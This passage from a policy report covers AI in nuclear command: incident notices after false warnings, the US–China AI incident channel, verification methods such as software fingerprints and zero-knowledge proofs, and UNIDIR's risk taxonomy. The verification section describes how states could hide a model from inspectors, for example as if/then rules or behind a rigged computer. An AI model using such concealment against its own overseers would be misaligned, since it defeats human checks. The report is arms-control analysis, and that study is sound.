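Gryazin also proposes advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, modelled on the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states about conventional forces. States can exploit the thresholds in such agreements. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced an exercise with 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers, but Western governments believed the true number was far higher. A rule that covered only "fully autonomous" systems would encourage similar evasion.

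A pledge not to attack NC3 has a working model in South Asia. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several crises. The lists cover sites such as reactors and enrichment plants but not command posts. States would be much more reluctant to list those, and many also serve conventional forces. Cyber operations raise a further problem because an intruder who can read data can often also change it, so a defender who finds the intrusion cannot tell which was intended. A pledge covering only early-warning satellites and the links that carry launch orders would be easier to draft, as would Wehsener and colleagues' suggested norm against poisoning safety-critical data.

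Of the proposed measures, giving leaders more time to decide would reduce the danger most, but it would also require the most from states. Su and colleagues point out that the United States, Britain and France committed to procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" in the same 2022 working paper in which they promised human control. That wording would permit a minimum waiting period for human checks, which has little downside for a state that can retaliate from submarines. The laureates and Gryazin want states to go further and take missiles off alert. Critics object that in a crisis, two states with de-alerted missiles might race to put them back on alert, each reading the other's precautions as preparation for attack. De-alerting is safer if restoring the missiles takes days and both sides can see it happening.

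### A notice after a false warning

The lists of proposals rarely include the text of a message that an officer could send at two in the morning. A usable incident notice would need five elements:

- Trigger: officers judge a warning of attack to be false after anyone has briefed a leader or changed the readiness of nuclear forces.
- Content: the time of the event; its type (sensor fault, software fault, suspected interference or unknown); whether it is over; any change in readiness; and the time of the next message.
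- Sender: the duty officer at a risk reduction centre, with standing permission to send the notice without asking a minister.
- Deadline: five minutes after the judgement, with a short account of the fault within thirty days.
- Reply: an acknowledgement within two minutes, and within fifteen minutes a statement on whether the recipient has changed the readiness of its own forces.

The trigger does not mention AI. Officers will seldom know in the first few minutes whether a model, a sensor or an intruder caused the error, so if they had to report only "AI incidents", they would have a reason to wait until they knew the cause. The trigger also leaves less to the sender's discretion than the 1971 agreement does, because whether someone briefed the leader is a matter of fact.

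Suppose two rivals, A and B, have adopted this notice. At 02:00, a program that merges A's satellite and radar data reports six missiles coming from B. At 02:03, A briefs its leader and orders bomber crews to start their engines. At 02:06, an officer calls the radar sites, whose screens show nothing. At 02:08, A's commanders judge the warning false. By then, B's satellites have detected the heat of the engines, and B's officers are wondering why A is preparing its bombers.

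A's duty officer sends the notice at 02:12, giving the type as "unknown". B acknowledges it at 02:13 and replies at 02:24 that it has changed nothing. At 02:40, A's crews shut down their engines, which B can see.

The notice addressed the later danger that B would misread A's reaction, raise its own readiness and so appear to confirm A's alarm. It did not help correct the false alarm. During the eight minutes when A's officers believed missiles might be coming, they had nothing to report. Asking B whether it had launched would not have helped, because B would have said no in either case. The error was caught through an independent line to the radar sites.

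A dishonest state could send the same notice to cover real preparations, so B should not rely on the message alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose B initially puts the chance that the engines mean an attack at 1%. If half of attackers and 95% of honest states would send such a notice, receiving it lowers the chance only to about 0.5%. If 5% of attackers and 95% of honest states would then shut the engines down, seeing them stop lowers it to about 0.03%. This example treats the two signals as independent, but it shows why a notice should commit its sender to something the other side can observe.

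### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have tried to arrange an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials had high hopes for talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. Interest revived in May 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

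On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That may have helped, since they had derailed the talks in 2024. Within a week, the two governments announced the alert system and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

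*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a communication channel. The White House said it was for "SI incidents" (super intelligence), and the Chinese State Council said it was for "AI incidents". Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. The White House gave no start date, and the governments have not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). None of the five elements of a usable notice is public.

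Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to be used for civilian incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

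This channel could reduce nuclear risk most when an AI agent strays into a military network. The victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack, and a prompt message could correct that. The channel would be poorly suited to a false missile warning, because it would apply only after officers had decided that AI was responsible. The United States and China also have no equivalent of the 1971 agreement or the 1988 launch notices, though China warned Washington before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

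On 10 November 2026 Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests the channel was not yet running. He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping reached their oral understanding on military AI in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unconfirmed whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November or whether the channel has opened.

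At the three-way meeting that day, Xi made a broader proposal for regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among China, Russia and the United States, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Such a mechanism would come closer to nuclear command than the AI channel does. Gryazin recommends that the P5 work together on keeping people in control, telling each other about incidents, and deciding how warning systems should handle AI-produced assessments.

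### Do such measures fail in a crisis?

Governments tend to stop talking when they are angry, which is when they most need a channel. China suspended its maritime safety meetings with the US military in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two armies have a hotline.

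Routine notices have been more reliable than political meetings. Russia warned the United States before the Dnipro strike even during a war, and India and Pakistan have never missed a January exchange of lists. A clerk or duty officer can send such messages under standing orders, whereas a minister may refuse a telephone call in protest. AI incident notices are therefore more likely to be sent during a crisis if a permanent centre handles them, and the US–China channel would be more secure if neither government could easily suspend it along with the dialogue.

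A confidence-building measure (CBM) can be informative even when a state does not comply with it. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it was massing troops near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The measure did not prevent the war, but Russia's refusal to answer was one more warning for governments that doubted an invasion was coming. No CBM can stop a leader who wants to attack, so the case for these measures is that they can help prevent wars that neither side wants.

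### Secrecy and legitimacy

Militaries worry that CBMs will give away secrets, and for incident notices the worry is reasonable. A prompt notice would show a hacker who had tampered with a warning system whether the attack worked and how quickly anyone noticed. The sender can limit the damage by leaving out the cause and by reporting only after an alarm has changed something, such as the movement of bombers, which a rival may already have seen. Frequent notices would also show that a system is unreliable. This would hurt the sender's reputation, but it would give the other side good reason to wait before reacting to the next strange movement. Triolo thinks the durability of the US–China channel will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

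Some opponents of nuclear weapons fear instead that common rules will make AI in nuclear command look acceptable. A standard for testing warning software does imply that software meeting it may be used. States that approve such a standard could cite it for years against anyone who wanted the software removed.

The objection is much weaker against notices, restraint and longer decision time. A duty to report false warnings applies whether the cause is a training tape or a neural network, so governments can accept it without endorsing the use of AI. De-alerting makes every kind of false alarm less dangerous. The Rome Declaration's participants, who want to abolish nuclear weapons, asked for it alongside a treaty on AI. Gryazin also presents practical risk reduction as a complement to disarmament, useful while wider negotiations are blocked. Governments that want to avoid endorsing AI in nuclear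 command could start with these measures and leave testing standards until they have agreed on which functions AI should never perform.

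## Verification: can a promise about software be checked?

Even with most confidence-building measures in place, governments would still have to rely on each other's statements about what happens inside a command bunker. Verification would give them evidence to check those statements. No nuclear-armed state has publicly agreed to let another examine how its nuclear command divides work between people and software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly demanded such control in resolution 80/23 but asked only for voluntary reports on it.

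### What inspectors would look for

An inspector cannot look for "human control", because governments have not agreed on what it means. A verifiable rule has to be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. States could make three kinds of claim that meet this standard:

- No AI performs a given function, such as sending launch orders.
- A launch requires a human act, such as two officers turning keys.
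- The software in use has passed an agreed test, for example on how often it reports an attack that is not happening.

The absence of AI is the hardest thing to prove. Inspectors would have to search every computer that could perform the function and recognise AI when they found it. A trained model is a file of numbers with a short program to run it, and engineers could hide the file among other data. They can also turn a small model into a long list of if/then rules that looks like ordinary automation.

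A required human act is easier to check because it happens in a known place, with equipment that inspectors can touch. But inspectors can confirm only that an officer must turn a key, not whether the officer would have the time and information to decide well. To check a test result, they need evidence that the test took place and that the software now running is the version that passed.

### Why counting missiles worked

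Cold War arms treaties limited objects that were large, few and slow to build. A missile silo takes months to dig and cannot move, so satellites will eventually photograph it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments verified these and other nuclear agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to verify their first limits in 1972. Under later treaties, each side also declared where its missiles were and let the other send inspectors.

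The inspectors counted missiles, measured them and read their serial numbers. Resident teams of 30 monitors outside former missile assembly plants checked outgoing loads large enough to hide a banned missile. The two countries also agreed not to cover mobile missiles with nets, and sometimes opened the roofs of shelters so that satellites could see inside.

Declarations helped even when they were false, because they gave inspectors specific claims to check against other evidence. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. According to the shipping documents, the barite was for acid filtration, and the agency counted the discrepancy as part of its evidence that Syria had been building a secret reactor.

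Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type, and those systems detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier systems did worse. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Because the record of known failures excludes cheating that nobody discovered, it probably makes inspections look somewhat more effective than they were.

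Software lacks the properties that made missiles easy to count. Satellites cannot detect it, and an engineer can copy it to a hundred computers in minutes or delete it before inspectors arrive. An overnight update can also change what a warning program does, so a program that passes inspection may break the rules the next day, which is very unlikely for a missile.

Inspectors also have no natural unit to count. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' Washington meeting, the nuclear-policy scholar Ankit Panda pointed out that inspectors know from physics roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium matters. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms. Nobody can name a comparable amount of code or computing power that makes a warning centre dangerous.

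### Checking the chips

Much recent research on AI treaties focuses on monitoring the computers that run the software, because the software itself is invisible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much electricity the chips use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The three technical layers still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a cheat might be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the system.

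Baker and colleagues designed these layers for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that merges radar and satellite data, for example, may need only one ordinary server. Two of the layers, chip features and devices that intercept data, might also reveal how a state uses a few copies of a very large model, but both still have unsolved technical and security problems.

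*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that hardware is more promising, hypothesizing that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. If research confirms this, states could limit the computing power used for military AI and monitor compliance. The hypothesis looks doubtful for nuclear command, where the danger depends mainly on what a program does. For example, a tiny program that falsely reports an attack could do more harm than a huge one that schedules maintenance.

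Language models are a partial exception, because training a leading one requires an enormous data centre. Hardware monitoring might therefore show which models a country has trained, but it probably would not reveal that an officer had installed one in a bunker to write the president's briefings.

### Methods for nuclear command

Checking nuclear command systems would require methods that can examine a single room, cable or program. Most of these methods already exist in some form for other purposes.

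| Method | What it could help to show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exercises | Crews carry out the human steps | Familiar for conventional forces |
| Inspection of two-person steps | A launch requires a human act | Techniques exist, but no state has agreed to use them in launch centres |
| One-way links | AI on another network cannot send commands to launch equipment | Devices are on sale, but rivals have no joint way to inspect them |
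| Software fingerprints | The installed program is the approved version | The mathematics is mature, but reading a rival's computer reliably is not |
| Proofs that hide the code | A program has a stated property | Research stage |
| National audits | Software met a test standard | Could start now, with limited value to rivals |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | A state is hiding a violation | Already in use, with unpredictable results |

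#### Watching people and tracing wires

In an observed exercise, the host invites officers from a rival state to watch a simulated alarm. The officers follow it from the software's first report to the point where the crews would fire, and note how long people take and whether any step goes ahead without human involvement. Choosing the crew or the date at short notice would make the exercise harder to fake.

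At the end of 1999, the US and Russian governments feared that old software would mishandle the new year and produce a false alarm, so Russian officers spent several weeks in Colorado watching US missile-warning data alongside Americans. This is a precedent of sorts, although the officers did not inspect the code. The main weakness of an exercise is that the host can use different software or faster procedures in a real crisis. Visitors would also learn how quickly the host can react.

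Inspectors could get firmer evidence from equipment that requires two people. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. An inspection could run as follows:

1. The host supplies a drawing of the launch circuit.
2. Inspectors compare the drawing with the wiring, much as the IAEA compares nuclear plants with their floor plans during and after construction.
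3. With the missile disconnected, one officer turns a switch and nothing happens. Both officers turn their switches and a test lamp lights.
4. Inspectors seal the cabinet and return at short notice to see whether anyone has opened it.

A hidden path inside a chip could still bypass the switches, and the host would worry that inspectors might tamper with the equipment. The method also checks only the last human act in the chain. Officers would still turn their keys if faulty software had misled the president into giving a valid order.

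A one-way link, or data diode, is a physical device that lets information travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, with nothing that could send a signal back. Nuclear power plants use these devices to publish readings without letting outsiders send commands in. In nuclear command, launch equipment could use one to report its condition to an AI maintenance program that could not send anything back.

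This would be one way to build the "firebreaks" that Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss. Inspectors could confirm the direction of the link without reading any data that crosses it. But launch equipment must be able to receive orders, so inspectors would also have to examine that channel and rule out any others. The Stuxnet computer worm reached the controls of Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

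#### Fingerprints and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. If someone changes one letter in the file, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. A state could use this to show that it has not altered approved software:

1. Auditors examine a program and approve it.
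2. The state adds a secret random number to the file, computes the fingerprint and gives the fingerprint to its rival. The random number prevents the rival from identifying the program by guessing at its contents.
3. Months later, inspectors choose a computer at random and have it produce the fingerprint of the installed program, using the same random number.
4. If the two fingerprints match, the program is the one that the auditors approved.

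*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a related method for warheads. A state would commit to a full list of its warheads without showing it, then reveal individual entries for inspectors to check. The idea goes back at least to 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin suggested it for NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

The third step is the weak point because a computer can be rigged to hold an approved copy for inspectors to measure while it runs something else. The measurement therefore has to come from hardware that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues treat untrusted chip suppliers as a severe security problem. Updates are also a problem, because an urgent repair would change the fingerprint and look like a violation. Nor does a match show whether the approved program is any good.

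A zero-knowledge proof would go further by showing that a secret object has some property while revealing nothing else about it. The clearest example is a method from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, described in *ZKPs* (2020), for showing that two warheads are identical. The host prepares two films that already carry a negative image of the warhead and seals them in boxes. Inspectors decide which box goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one they want to check. Radiation passing through each warhead adds a positive image to the negative. If the warheads match, both films turn a uniform grey that reveals nothing about the design.

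A host who substitutes a fake can prepare one film to match it, but has to guess where the inspectors will place that film. The chance of escaping detection is 1 in 2 in a single round and 1 in 1,024 after ten independent rounds. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a successful experiment that used test objects instead of warheads.

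A state would give a rival its program's digital fingerprint and a mathematical proof about the program, which might show that the program never sends a launch message without first receiving two valid codes. The rival could check the proof without seeing the program. However, the codes might come from another program instead of two officers, and nobody can prove that software preserves "human control" until governments define the phrase mathematically. Proofs about large neural networks also require a great deal of computing.

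A cruder alternative is a sealed computer, examined by both sides, that runs an agreed test on the secret software and displays only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues propose small, jointly secured clusters of chips for this kind of confidential analysis. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that states first agree on what to share, from model weights and code to training data and logs, so that none has to hand over everything. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed similar equipment that measured plutonium hidden from view and showed a green or red light. Each side still had to check that the other had not rigged the equipment to show a false result.

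#### Auditors, spies and insiders

National audits would require the least cooperation. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check them. The Federation of American Scientists lists what such an audit should test, including false alarms, resistance to manipulation, changes in a model's performance over time, and how well people and software work together. Auditors with security clearances could examine real systems, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to see.

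A government's rivals would have little reason to believe auditors it appoints and pays, and some nuclear-armed states have no institution that could safely criticise the armed forces. A government could make its audit somewhat more convincing by letting rivals submit test cases. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full secret report, a short code computed from the text. If it released the report years later, or showed it to a mediator in a dispute, others could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

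Every other method depends on the host state's cooperation, so intelligence and whistleblowers are the main protection against undeclared systems. Former insiders, for example, revealed much of what the public knows about Perimeter. In 1986 an Israeli technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs of the reactor site where he had worked. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

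Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect employees who talk to inspectors. For example, an AI company could periodically send many employees to a building controlled by the inspecting side, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had said anything. This suits a company with hundreds of researchers better than a nuclear command program, which may have a small team of officers who could face treason charges for talking to foreigners.

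Intelligence can also mislead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts how American analysts concluded in 2002, with almost no direct evidence, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them. An agency that expected a rival to hide its software could easily make the same mistake.

### An illustrative inspection

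Suppose a state has 40 command sites and breaks an agreement on software at two of them. Inspectors choose ten sites at random. The chance that they don't choose the first offending site is 30/40, and the chance that they then don't choose the second is 29/39, so the chance that they visit neither is 56%. If they recognise every violation at the sites they visit, they have a 44% chance of finding at least one.

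Now suppose they recognise a violation only 30% of the time, because the software is well hidden or they are allowed to see too little. The sample contains no offending site in 55.8% of cases, one in 38.5% and both in 5.8%. The chance of finding nothing is:

0.558 + (0.385 × 0.7) + (0.058 × 0.7²) ≈ 0.86

The chance of detection therefore falls to about 14%.

| How often inspectors recognise a violation | 10 of 40 sites inspected | All 40 sites inspected |
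|---|---|---|
| Always | 44% | 100% |
| 30% of the time | 14% | 51% |

Skilled inspectors at ten sites would do almost as well as poor inspectors at all forty. Missile inspectors could recognise a missile on sight, so they could rely mostly on more visits and better sampling. For software, money would be better spent on learning to recognise violations than on visiting more sites.

If inspectors draw a new random sample every year for four years, the chance of at least one detection rises to 90% with perfect recognition and 47% with poor recognition. The second figure is probably too high, because a trick that fools inspectors in the first year may fool them every year. Both figures assume that the state leaves the software in place between visits and has declared all its sites. Inspectors would have no chance of finding software at an undeclared 41st site.

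False accusations make the problem worse. Suppose inspectors with poor recognition also report violations at 5% of compliant sites. A state that complied everywhere would face at least one accusation in 40% of inspection rounds, and the cheating state in 48%. An accusation would then be almost no evidence of cheating, but it would still be enough to wreck an agreement.

### Transparency against security

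Even inspectors who could recognise every violation would need permission to enter. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides cannot make a deal that leaves either of them secure.

Their model includes a condition under which one state will keep its side of a deal without inspections. In slightly simplified notation:

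δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, *G* is the gain from cheating successfully, *k* is the cost of trying, and *δ* discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

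For a battleship, *k* is large, *λ* is small in any one period because construction takes years, and *τ* is high because shipyards are hard to hide. Britain, the United States and Japan limited battleships between the world wars and needed no inspectors. For software, *k* is close to zero, *λ* is close to 1 and *τ* is low. The model also assumes that a rival immediately learns of successful cheating. That is reasonable for a battleship but not for a computer program, so software is harder to control than the formula suggests.

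Inspections raise *τ* but can weaken the state that admits them. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have shown France how few supplies Britain had. In the 1990s, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspectors at the office's sites even after suspending the programmes, and Washington took this as a sign of guilt.

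Inspecting nuclear command systems raises much the same difficulty as inspecting Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. To show that a person stands between the software and the missiles, a state would have to reveal where that person sits and how orders reach them. An enemy could use this information to stop orders from getting through. Access to the code would also help hackers look for faults.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Both properties make arms control difficult for AI, because the same model can summarise weather reports or warnings of attack, and one data system may serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

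The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a possible model for reducing the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet officials in its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was narrower access, including a sensor at one plant's exit that could detect whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

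The closest equivalents in nuclear command are inspections of launch switches and one-way links, because in each case inspectors can settle a single question while learning little else. States could practise both without exposing any current system. The United States has turned some old Minuteman launch centres into museums, where Russian and Chinese specialists could trace the wiring and try to defeat the seals. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

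### Is verification necessary if every leader wants control?

Some people doubt that human control needs verification, because they think no leader wants to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Official statements are consistent with this view. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States told the 2026 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia reported that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call the one-sentence statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024 an agreement, but thinks it shows that the two countries share an intent.

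In Coe and Vaynman's formula, *G* is zero or less for a leader who gains nothing from automation. The right side of the formula, which represents the temptation to break the promise, is then never positive, so the promise holds even if nobody can detect a violation.

The difficulty is that a leader may prefer human control and still fear being slower than a rival. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to put more automation and AI into its nuclear forces. Suppose, with invented values, that a leader rates the possible outcomes as follows:

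| | Rival keeps people in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps people in control | 4 | 0 |
| Leader automates | 3 | 2 |

The leader's favourite outcome is for both sides to keep people in control. If *p* is the estimated chance that the rival does so, keeping people in control is worth 4*p* on average and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping people in control is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two leaders who both want human control could therefore both automate if neither trusts the other that much.

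Even imperfect verification could help. Evidence that raised the estimate from 60% to 70% would change the decision. A safer nuclear force could have the same effect. If the leader's submarines would survive an attack, being slower would do little harm, and the 0 in the table might rise to 2. Keeping people in control would then be the better choice at any *p* above zero, even without inspections.

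Self-interest is more likely to lead states to keep humans in control of the launch decision than of the warnings and advice that precede it, so verification is needed most in those earlier steps. It is also hardest there, because inspectors can trace a launch switch much more easily than a program's influence on a briefing.

North Korea benefits from doubt about whether its retaliation is automatic, so it would have no interest in letting anyone verify that a person still decides whether to retaliate.

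### AI as a tool for verifying disarmament

AI could also help inspectors check limits on the weapons themselves. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly said that states should fully explore AI's potential to improve the verification of nuclear disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists classifies some forms of verification support as lower-risk uses of AI.

The most obvious use of software in verification is to sort through material that people do not have time to examine. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones and mark new trenches or fences. It can find the few minutes of video from a nuclear plant in which a container moves, and help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. It could also search trade records for discrepancies like the one in Syria's account of the barite.

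Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 satellite images show a treaty violation. A program that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other images would flag 18 violations and about 1,000 images that show none. Analysts would study about 1,018 images instead of 100,000. About 98% of the flags would be false, but each would take an analyst a few minutes to check. A single false alarm in an early-warning centre could do far more harm, so an error rate that is acceptable in verification can be intolerable in nuclear command.

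Two violations would still go unnoticed, and a state that knew how the program worked could try to disguise its activities. Analysts could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the images that the program had passed. A government could also use generative AI to fabricate a photograph of a violation, or claim that a real one was AI-generated. Inspectors would need cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to each image at the moment of capture.

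Governments would also have to agree on who builds and runs the software, since few would accept an accusation based on a program that a rival had trained in secret. The UN General Assembly established a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification in resolution 80/53. The group could compare such tools on the same set of images.

Even with better tools, transparency would still conflict with security. Software that helps confirm how many mobile missile launchers a state has dismantled could also help an enemy find those it has kept. A state that feared this might refuse the monitoring or move its launchers more often, which would make them harder to count. States could limit the danger by letting the software analyse only images from agreed places and times, such as a day when each side displays its launchers in the open.

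## UNIDIR: mandate, methods and work on AI

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, supplies every UN member with research on the risks of nuclear command software. Diplomats from rival states can all read this research, even though they cannot examine each other's software. UNIDIR has published a good deal on military AI, but little of that work deals with nuclear weapons.

### Mandate and autonomy

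In December 1979, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set up the institute, according to the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024). It opened in 1980 and has had a permanent statute since 1984. The statute directs it to do independent research, give states fuller information on security and disarmament, and help all states take an informed part in negotiations. This help matters most to small delegations, which may have one diplomat covering every disarmament forum and no engineers to consult.

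UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. According to UNIDIR, the Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting a Board of Trustees, and the director runs the institute under the board's general directives. The trustees approve the institute's programme of work and also serve as the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. Robin Geiss, a German professor of international law, has been director since April 2021. He also sits on the Advisory Board, so the body that oversees the institute is not entirely independent of its director.

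UNIDIR researchers publish under their own names, with a notice that the views are theirs and not those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors. This lets them write things that no group of governments would approve line by line, but it also lets any government ignore their conclusions.

UNIDIR's powers are limited to research, training and advice. It cannot negotiate on behalf of states, inspect their forces or require them to answer questions, and its staff have no right to see classified systems. Their knowledge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comes from public documents, other scholars and whatever officials choose to tell them.

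### Staff and money

UNIDIR had 77 full-time positions in 2025, with staff from 40 countries, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). They produced 132 publications and held 175 events on subjects from small arms to space. Researchers generally work as individual contractors, and only programme heads, their deputies and a few core officials have UN staff contracts.

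UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. The UN's regular budget provided about $786,000 of the 2025 total, or 6%, mostly to pay the director and one senior administrator. Voluntary contributions made up 87%. European governments and the European Union gave about $9.3 million, roughly four-fifths of the voluntary money, including about $2 million each from the EU and Germany.

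In 2025, UNIDIR's donors tied 44% of their money closely to particular purposes and 49% more loosely to a research programme. The director could spend the remaining 7%, or $909,856, freely. Subjects that no donor wants to fund have to compete for this unrestricted money.

UNIDIR's finances are getting tighter. It has left its deputy director's post vacant and in 2026 was arguing against a 20% cut to its share of the UN budget. It conservatively forecasts that it will spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027, which would reduce its balance to $6.4 million.

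### How a study takes shape

UNIDIR's project on confidence-building measures for AI began with a framing paper that Ioana Puscas, one of its researchers, published on 19 December 2022. She planned to map the risks first and then work with governments, companies and other specialists to explore which measures might reduce them.

Puscas's *AI and International Security*, published in October 2023, sets out a taxonomy of risks. For the report, she interviewed seven specialists during 2023, including Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and one who remained anonymous. Colleagues at UNIDIR advised her, and four outside reviewers read the report.

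None of the named interviewees or reviewers worked at a Russian or Chinese institution. Puscas widened the range of views by quoting papers that delegations had submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The State of Palestine had warned that faulty sensors or hackers could make such weapons dangerous, and Russia had listed loss of control through technical failure or hacking among the risks of weapons that use AI. The two governments described much the same danger, though they disagreed about what rules were needed. Such quotations are useful to diplomats because a Russian delegate cannot easily dismiss a risk that appears in Russia's own paper.

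Puscas did not rank the risks in her taxonomy, estimate how likely they were or propose measures, which she thought governments and others concerned should shape themselves. These omissions make the taxonomy easier for rival states to accept, because they do not have to take sides, but less helpful for setting priorities. A delegation with time to pursue only one proposal cannot use the taxonomy to tell whether poisoned data or overtrusting operators are the bigger problem.

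### The risk taxonomy

Of the taxonomy's six categories, the first three concern the technology and its users, and the last three concern international security.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Software fails without any attack | A drone's navigation software fails over cluttered terrain, and the drone crosses a tense border |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker copies, corrupts or disables a model | Someone queries a model often enough to build a close copy |
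| Human–machine interaction | People trust software too much or too little | Operators miss a failure after a long run of good results |
| Miscalculation | Decision-makers misread a rival or a battlefield | A language model gives a misleading summary of intelligence |
| Escalation | A conflict grows in scope or intensity | Autonomous weapons react to each other faster than commanders can step in |
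| Proliferation | More states or groups obtain dangerous capabilities | Software for discovering drugs designs toxic molecules |

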